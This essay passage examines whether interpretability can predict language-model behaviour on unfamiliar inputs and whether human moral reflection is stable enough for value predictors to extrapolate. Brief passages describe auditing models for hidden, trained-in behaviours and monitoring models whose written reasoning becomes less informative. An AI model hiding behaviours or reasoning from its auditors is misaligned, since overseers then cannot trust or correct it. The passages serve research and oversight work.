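In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers a single language model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, would get right. They used five tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, judging whether a price is within a range, recalling facts, answering exam questions and following an instruction.

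In the price task, a model decides whether an item costs between \$5 and \$10. One algorithm for this is to compare the price with each limit and then combine the results. Researchers can find where the network stores one of these results by copying activity between calculations. Suppose the model correctly answers "yes" for a \$7 item and "no" for a \$12 item. If copying a piece of activity from the \$12 calculation into the \$7 calculation changes the answer to "no", that piece probably stores the result of the comparison with the upper limit. It is a *causal feature*, because changing it changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

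The first method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model still uses this step on an unfamiliar question. The researchers transplant the relevant activity from the unfamiliar question into $k$ familiar questions that the model answers correctly. In one version, the score is the share of transplants that produce the answer the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{transplants that give the expected answer}}{k}$$

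A low score suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, so the answer is less likely to be right.

The second method, *value probing*, trains a simple program on familiar questions to read the intermediate result, such as "above the limit" or "below the limit", from the model's internal activity. If the program can confidently read a result on an unfamiliar question, the researchers predict that the model's answer is right. If the activity falls between the two categories or resembles neither, they predict a mistake. Neither method requires knowing the correct answer to the unfamiliar question.

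Huang and colleagues made the questions unfamiliar in ten ways, including replacing dollar signs with lira signs, adding typing errors and changing the language of people's names. They measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten conditions. With lira signs, it ranked the correct answer higher 86 percent of the time, compared with at most 63 percent for methods based on the model's own confidence. Value probing was less consistent and did worse than the confidence-based methods in several conditions.

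The researchers also trained a program to predict success directly from the model's activity at the end of the question. It ranked 96 percent of pairs correctly when prices were in dollars but only 63 percent when they were in lira. It had apparently learned something that accompanied correct answers only in the familiar format. The same kind of program trained on the causal features did only slightly better, falling from 96 to 69 percent, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 91 to 86 percent. In this task, identifying the causal features was therefore not enough, and the researchers also had to test whether the step still worked.

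The methods had less of an advantage when the researchers knew little about how the model solved a task. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because subjects such as law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so there was no detailed algorithm to check. Predicting moral reflection is more like these exam questions than the price task, because there is no agreed list of its steps.

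### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of Huang and colleagues are mostly compatible with those of Li and colleagues. The first study compared features inside one model and found that causal features were generally more reliable when the questions changed. The second compared many networks and found that a feature can reveal which rule a network has learned even if it doesn't help carry out that rule. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose measles from the rash, although the rash doesn't cause the disease.

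But Huang and colleagues also conclude that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket experiment is a counterexample to this as a general claim, because it shows that a feature can be informative without being causal. Causal features may still usually be the safer choice.

The two approaches have different weaknesses when applied to predictions about values. Researchers would need other models already known to work like A or B to establish that a pattern indicates predictor A. The pattern might also become unreliable if developers began selecting models that have it. Huang and colleagues' approach can be applied to a single model answering a single question, but researchers have to know which steps lead to a correct answer, which they do for prices but not for a thousand years of reflection.

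### The regress objection

Sceptics can reply that an explanation of a model's internals is itself a theory that researchers have tested on familiar data. If a hundred correct predictions about weekend deliberative polls don't justify trusting a prediction about what people would value after a thousand years of reflection, it isn't obvious why a hundred successful tests of the explanation would.

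*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is a practical problem. Researchers often make a network easier to understand by keeping only the strongest patterns in its activity. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, simplified the part that directs attention, and compared each simplified network with its original.

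When the researchers reduced that part to four dimensions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Anyone who had treated it as an explanation of the original would have wrongly expected the original to fail. Another simplified version, which could attend to only one bracket at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings, so it would have led people to overestimate the original.

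The strongest patterns in a network's activity aren't always the most important ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When researchers kept only the two strongest components of its activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. A simplified account of a value predictor could similarly include its knowledge of political camps and leave out how it responds to a new argument.

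Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in code-completion networks that they trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified networks matched the originals less well in the new languages, especially when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. But the simplifications worked about as well for Java programs with deeper nesting as for familiar ones, so whether an explanation holds on new cases can depend on how those cases differ. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

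### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, raised a related difficulty: more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is on but not both, or checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first.

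The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search its parts exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or subnetworks, that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logical steps. They also searched the network for two algorithms chosen in advance and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

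When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so these results don't show how severe the problem is for them.

The explanations for "exclusive or" all give the same answers, so someone who only wants to predict those answers doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters if the explanations disagree about a case that someone cares about. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons (the small units that make up a network) makes it choose masculine words. The neuron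 could represent "doctor" or "man", and sentences like those in the training data can't show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

The same ambiguity could arise in the street-lamp example, where a piece of the model's activity might represent either a resident's education or whether the resident already knows the facts about taxes, moths and burglaries. To tell which, researchers would need to ask the model about educated residents who don't know the facts, or less educated ones who do.

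### Can researchers escape the regress?

In both the bracket and price experiments, researchers used familiar data to find something inside a model that helped them predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. So explanations can extend to new cases despite the regress. The remaining objection is that we don't know in advance which ones will.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be the only correct one as long as it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable where the rival explanations agree, but researchers need stricter standards where they don't. They could require an explanation to account for why the parts it leaves out don't matter, for instance, or to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to be enough, since simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments.

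A stronger reply is that researchers can test an explanation of a model without knowing the correct answer, so they can test it on the thousand-year question itself. If the explanation implies that the model's answer depends on the night nurses' argument, they can disable the activity that represents this argument and see whether the answer changes.

This largely answers the regress objection about the model, though not the separate doubt about people. Researchers could still overlook something, but they would no longer be extrapolating from one kind of question to another.

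Neuroscientists have benefited from testing a wider range of cases. Friedman and colleagues describe how early retina research used simple bars and grids, which could never have revealed that some cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background. Researchers discovered these cells when they used more natural images. They could show a retina anything they liked, just as researchers can give a model any question.

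### How much of a large model can researchers understand?

The bracket networks had at most about 150,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, whereas large language models have many billions. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds two numbers used *attribution graphs*, which show how internal features influence one another as the model produces an answer. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a substitute network built to imitate the original, so the risk Friedman and colleagues identified applies to them.

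Researchers have recently become more optimistic about studying the original network directly. Many had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features that other methods have to learn, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

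In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are still not understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included.

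Work from Anthropic's fellows program supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. Although the topics seem unrelated, the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

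These results make it much easier to find out what a model represents, but researchers also need to know how the model combines these representations. Predictors A and B could both have neurons for taxes, moths and education, and differ only in which of those neurons affect the forecast.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a few neurons matter at a time. In one model, keeping just the strongest 8 percent or so of the neurons in the main groups studied made its predictions only slightly worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended this test to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each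 token, or piece of text, as the smallest.

The regress objection applies to this work too. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire used to work out what the neurons do, and whether its descriptions would hold for nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns a model has to learn on the spot. A good explanation should predict behaviour in these situations better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

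Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained on labelled examples. An auditor looking for a shortcut in a value predictor would have a harder task, since there might be no original version without the shortcut to compare it with.

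Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more important to look inside models, even though no one can yet fully explain how a large one works.

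### What would a test of a value predictor require?

Researchers could adapt the bracket experiment to predictions about values. They would first need many models that predict weekend polls equally well but use different methods. To get these, they could train models on polls in which better-educated people always know more of the relevant facts, so that education and knowledge are as hard to separate as counting and nesting were. They would then need new polls in which better-educated people don't know more of the relevant facts, such as one where the briefing papers contain facts that no one in town knew.

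Before anyone saw the models' predictions for these new polls, an interpretability team would examine the models on familiar questions and write down which models it expected to rely on education. The team's forecasts would have to beat those of people who knew only the models' training, confidence or written reasoning. This comparison is needed because the team might succeed by using information available without looking inside the models. In the bracket experiment, training settings alone predicted behaviour better than the models' internals did, as long as the settings were familiar.

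Polling real people is too expensive for an experiment as large as Li and colleagues', which used 1,000 unfamiliar strings. Researchers could start with simulated townspeople, programming how they change their minds, to test whether a model's method can be identified. Only polls of real people, ideally including some taken after months of discussion, could show whether the models with the better-looking method also make better predictions.

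None of the experiments described here used the internal workings of a model that predicts values to foretell its behaviour on unseen cases. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned competition with a similar design in mathematics. Participants will receive a difficult problem, a strong model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They will then judge, partly from the model's internal activity, whether it will still succeed after the change. The competition uses 180 problems, about half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight leading models from an earlier contest.

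The organizers have tried two simple methods on one fairly small model. A program that reads the model's internal activity was right 58 percent of the time, and one that uses signs of its uncertainty was right 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by 7 to 10 points. For each problem, Štefánik and colleagues also have a short program that calculates the right answer when the numbers change. Nobody can write such a program for the street lamp question, so each changed version would require another weekend of discussion.

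## Is human reflection stable enough to extrapolate?

Even if researchers understood a model completely and knew that it simulated human reflection faithfully, they would still need to know whether people's reflection works the same way after the first few days or years, and whether it leads to a single conclusion.

A little notation makes the requirement exact. Let $x_t$ be a person's views after $t$ steps of reflection, and $a_t$ the argument or experience that comes next. Then

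$$x_{t+1} = F_t(x_t, a_t)$$

where $F_t$ is the way the person's mind turns old views and a new argument into new views. Weekend polls give evidence about $F_t$ only for the first few steps. Anyone who extrapolates from them assumes that $F_t$ stays the same or changes in a known way. In the street-lamp example, the first weekend raised support for switching off the lamps by 15 points, from 40 to 55 percent. If researchers knew that each further weekend would move opinion half as far as the one before, they could add up the changes:

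$$15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + \dots = 30$$

They would predict 70 percent support in the end. But the calculation would be useless if, on the tenth weekend, residents began to ask why they should care about moths at all. Researchers could rule that out only if they already understood long reflection, so the extrapolation would again be circular.

What changes people's minds in the early steps also matters. If it is mostly reasons, a long-range prediction depends on which arguments people would eventually find. If it is mostly other people, the prediction depends on the company they keep, which would also change over a thousand years. If it is mostly framing, the prediction depends on who words the questions.

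### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies. The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and lightly glued it over the opposite statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back, leaving their ratings next to the opposite statements. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email to fight terrorism now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

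Participants then read out and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. People corrected about half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three raters, judging only the transcripts, all agreed on which side the participant was on. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

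These participants believed they had already taken the position, and they supplied the reasons themselves. Nobody had offered them an argument or told them what others thought. The same effect occurs in politics during election campaigns. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that Swedish voters detected no more than 22 percent of the answers that researchers had altered to place the voters in the opposite camp. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), 94 percent of participants accepted and justified moderate views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump that they had not expressed.

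The simulated South Koreans usually switched sides when researchers labelled an opposing argument as their own earlier statement. Real people also give a lot of weight to what they think they said before, so the switching may resemble human behavior.

Participants corrected about half of the reversals, so the experiment doesn't show that people have no stable moral views. Hall and colleagues suggest that some flexibility is sensible on questions as complicated as the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Because they told participants about the trick afterwards, they couldn't find out whether the new views would have lasted. If such views last, the effect of a small accident early in a long reflection could grow, because people would keep finding reasons for a position they took by mistake.

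### Studying the ethics of meat

Reasons had a better chance of influencing behavior in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), a study of 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. Some discussion groups read a philosopher's case against eating factory-farmed meat and debated it for 50 minutes, while the others did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers then looked at campus restaurant receipts, which were available for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least \$4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups.

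One of the three researchers, Eric Schwitzgebel, had predicted no detectable effect. In his earlier work, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often.

Stated opinions changed too. Afterwards, 43 percent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity groups. But students' opinions correlated only weakly with their purchases (−0.13). Emotion or a teacher's example might also have contributed more to the change than the argument did, because students could watch an optional video with footage from factory farms, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians.

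Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. All the students read the article, but only half saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students. Meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of purchases among those who saw the film and from 30 to 25 percent among those who didn't, and the smaller drop was barely statistically significant. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

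This is fairly good evidence that reading and discussing an argument can change both opinions and behaviour without upsetting footage or a vegetarian teacher. But a discussion also shows students what their classmates think, so the effect may not come from the argument alone. The share of students who anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day varied a lot between groups, and some teaching assistants noticed students following their peers.

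Other experiments show how much the result depends on what researchers measure. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that a film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), about 20 percent of British students who watched a video on the environment or animal ethics chose a plant-based dinner, compared with none of those who watched an unrelated video.

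The evidence on how long such changes last is mixed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a lesson on climate and health reduced the share of students' purchases that contained meat from about 58 to 54 percent, but the share returned to roughly its old level within the academic year. However, in a record of more than 100,000 meals, students who had learned about meat and climate change ate less meat for three years, with no sign of a reversal.

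### How long changed opinions last

The Dallas weekend's effects on policy opinions mostly did not last, although Ms. Magazine reported in 2020 that the weekend's effects had persisted. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each voter's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The scores changed a lot over the weekend, and on some immigration questions, Republicans moved by 40 percentage points. Ten months later, the voters had largely returned to their old positions. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, little or no effect seemed to remain.

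But the weekend did affect how people planned to vote. A year later, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by about 4 points, while the participants favoured him by about 28. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, since the participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing. A model that correctly predicted every answer at the end of the weekend could easily have failed to predict both the return to old opinions and the change in voting intentions.

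People may have returned to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments, or because they were swayed by the people around them, first in Dallas and then at home. They also heard new arguments during a bitter election campaign, which may have changed their minds. The organizers regard Sunday's answers as the public's considered judgment because people gave them while the issues were fresh. Someone else might say that a view people drop after ten months of ordinary life was never well considered. Anyone predicting the results of long reflection has to specify whether people spend all of it in a setting like the Dallas weekend or return to ordinary life in between.

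Some changes last longer. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* describes a six-day discussion of energy and climate that changed opinions in two of five policy areas, and the changes remained six months later. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, a study of about 40 people, counterarguments weakened non-political beliefs four times as much as political ones. Roughly three fifths of each effect remained about seven weeks later.

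Opinions can also reverse during a single event. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, at least 20 percent of participants in a Danish poll about joining the euro changed their minds more than once. *Deliberative Distortions?* finds that whether groups become more alike, more extreme or follow their dominant members depends on how organizers design the discussion. Asking a question can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

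So reasons, company and framing all affect short reflection, and how much each matters depends on the topic and setting. No experiment has shown how their relative influence changes as reflection gets longer.

### Which kind of reflection?

Even if people's minds changed in a perfectly regular way, a prediction would still have to specify the conditions of reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal, "maximize paperclips", is written in one part of its code. Its programmers could make it much more intelligent and check that the goal was still the same. But human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods, and idealization is supposed to turn this mixture into something coherent. If a person's true values are defined as whatever this process produces, nobody can check whether the process preserved them.

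Giving people all the relevant information seems to be the most neutral method. It corrects simple mistakes, such as caring about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unfeeling robot. But people who know all the same facts can still disagree about whether to give up a strong intuition for the sake of a simple theory. Carlsmith considers using whatever balance between intuition and simplicity works in science, which is close to the idea behind Shulman's plan. Carlsmith suggests that simplicity helps in science because the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply to values if there is no independent truth about them.

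People could use the method of reflection they already prefer. But they may be undecided about that too, and their preference may depend on what they last read or ate. They could also be mistaken about how to reflect, and this approach would give them no way to find out. Using the method they would prefer after reflection is circular. Successful brainwashing also produces a person who approves of it, so that kind of approval is not enough to justify a method.

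Reflection also has no obvious stopping point. Suppose someone defines your values as what ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Moral realists can reply that the right method of reflection is the one that leads to the moral truth, but they would need to know some of that truth already to recognize the method. People who only want a prediction can choose a method and ask what people would value after following it. That question is clear, but someone who prefers another method has no reason to accept the answer as a guide to what is valuable.

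### Contingent ways of doing philosophy

In his 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith suggests that the difficulty may extend to philosophical reasoning itself. Intelligent aliens would probably develop mathematics and science much like ours, because they could correct their mistakes by checking them against the subject matter. But they might extend moral concepts to new cases quite differently from us, without either side being wrong. Teaching an AI to do ethics our way would then resemble raising it in a culture more than teaching it physics.

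People could differ in the same way. Two people might begin with the same ideas about honesty and apply them differently to a situation neither has met before, even after careful thought. It may be unclear whether they reasoned differently or started with slightly different ideas. Carlsmith thinks this could also happen outside ethics, for example when scientific discoveries make it unclear whether an old concept still applies.

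Carlsmith presents this as plausible but not established, and Williamson's view that philosophy is a science suggests the opposite. If Carlsmith is right, there may be no single view that all careful human thinkers would approach. A particular person or tradition could still approach one, so anyone making a prediction would have to say whose way of thinking it follows.

Carlsmith offers some reassurance by arguing that unclear cases often matter less. If someone values life and can't decide whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive, the pattern probably has less of what they value. This is less reassuring for his example of medical experiments on pigs, since disagreement about how to apply moral concepts to a pig's pain doesn't make the pain milder.

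### When the order of arguments decides

Reflection is *path-dependent* if its result depends on the order in which people encounter arguments or experiences, even if they eventually encounter all of them. Carlsmith thinks reflection could be path-dependent even for people with full information, since much of what people value in ordinary life depends on whom they happened to meet and which books they read first.

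For example, an undecided resident of the town with the street lamps hears two arguments. The moth argument is that the lamps kill animals for convenience, and the nurse argument is that the town should stay open at night. The moth argument adds 2 points to the resident's total and the nurse argument subtracts 2, with a positive total favouring switching off the lamps. But whichever argument the resident hears first becomes a principle, and an argument that conflicts with an accepted principle counts only half as much.

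| Order | Calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Moths, then nurses | +2 − 1 = +1 | Switch the lamps off |
| Nurses, then moths | −2 + 1 = −1 | Keep the lamps on |

Residents who know the same facts and consider the same arguments, but hear them in different orders, reach opposite conclusions. Reconsidering doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a resident who has accepted the moth principle will still count the nurse argument at half weight and get +1 again, while one who began with the nurses will get −1 again. Both can truthfully say that they have reflected and stand by their answer.

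An objector could say that ideal reasoners would give both arguments full weight. The arguments would then tie, and something else would have to break the tie. The objector would also be proposing one method of idealization, which someone who thinks principles should guide later judgments could reasonably reject.

### What a faithful simulator would report

A faithful simulator of this resident would have to produce both answers, depending on the order. If researchers ran it 1,000 times and chose the order at random, about 500 runs would end with the lamps off and 500 with them on. More evidence could make a model more confident if it is at 50 percent because it lacks evidence, but the simulator's split would remain because it already predicts exactly what would happen in each order.

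The town council can learn from the spread that this question has no single answer for reflection to reveal, and that whoever sets the agenda could decide the result. The council might then have residents hear both arguments together, or make the decision itself and take responsibility for it. If the simulator gave the same answer in all 1,000 runs on another question, the council would know that the order of these arguments didn't matter there.

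Researchers could also use the spread to test the simulator by giving real groups the same two arguments in opposite orders. If the groups reached very different views, a model that predicted the same result for both would be missing something about how people think.

But the percentages would mean less than they seem to, because the even split came from using each order half the time. If nine in ten runs began with the moths, 900 runs would end in favor of switching off the lamps and 100 in favor of keeping them on. How often to use each order is a choice within the idealization, and there is no neutral way to make it. That choice affects which answers occur at all less than it affects their percentages.

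### Conclusions that hold on every path

Reflection can be path-dependent on some questions without being path-dependent on all of them. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. They might disagree about strange new goods and still agree that torturing cats is a mistake. If every reasonable kind of reflection leads to the same conclusion, nobody has to choose one kind before relying on the prediction.

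A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests reaching such agreement in small steps, with each slightly improved version of a person approving the next. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. It would probably help most early on, when people are correcting obvious mistakes. The commenter expects hard choices between kinds of idealization to return later.

To test for stable conclusions, researchers could run a simulator while varying the order of arguments, the companions and the method of reflection. If none of 1,000 independent runs ended in approval of some practice, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all such runs would. That figure covers only the kinds of paths they sampled, and it applies to people only if the simulated people vary as much as real ones. The simulated South Koreans were far too similar to one another, and a simulator with that fault would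 show agreement where real people would disagree.

Seeing one long reflection settle down would not be enough to show that its outcome was predictable. The same problem arises with an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls soon becomes nearly constant, but if many people do this with separate urns, the final shares will be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. Someone who watched only one urn might think its result had been inevitable.

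Better evidence would come from real groups that start in different places. Researchers could randomly assign the order of the arguments and measure the gap between the groups after a day, a month and a year. If it shrank from 12 points to 6 and then to 3, that would suggest that the order matters less as people keep thinking. The researchers would also have to check that people weren't just forgetting the arguments, because the voters from Dallas also drifted back towards the control group. They could ask people to restate the arguments, and compare groups that continued to deliberate with groups that stopped. Similar results in countries with different moral traditions would strengthen the evidence.

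Predictions would be more reliable if every path of reflection led to the same values, but that agreement could have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of a person who seeks full information, whatever precautions they take. A faithful simulator would correctly predict that all these versions end up believing the idea, but people today might still have good reason not to adopt it.
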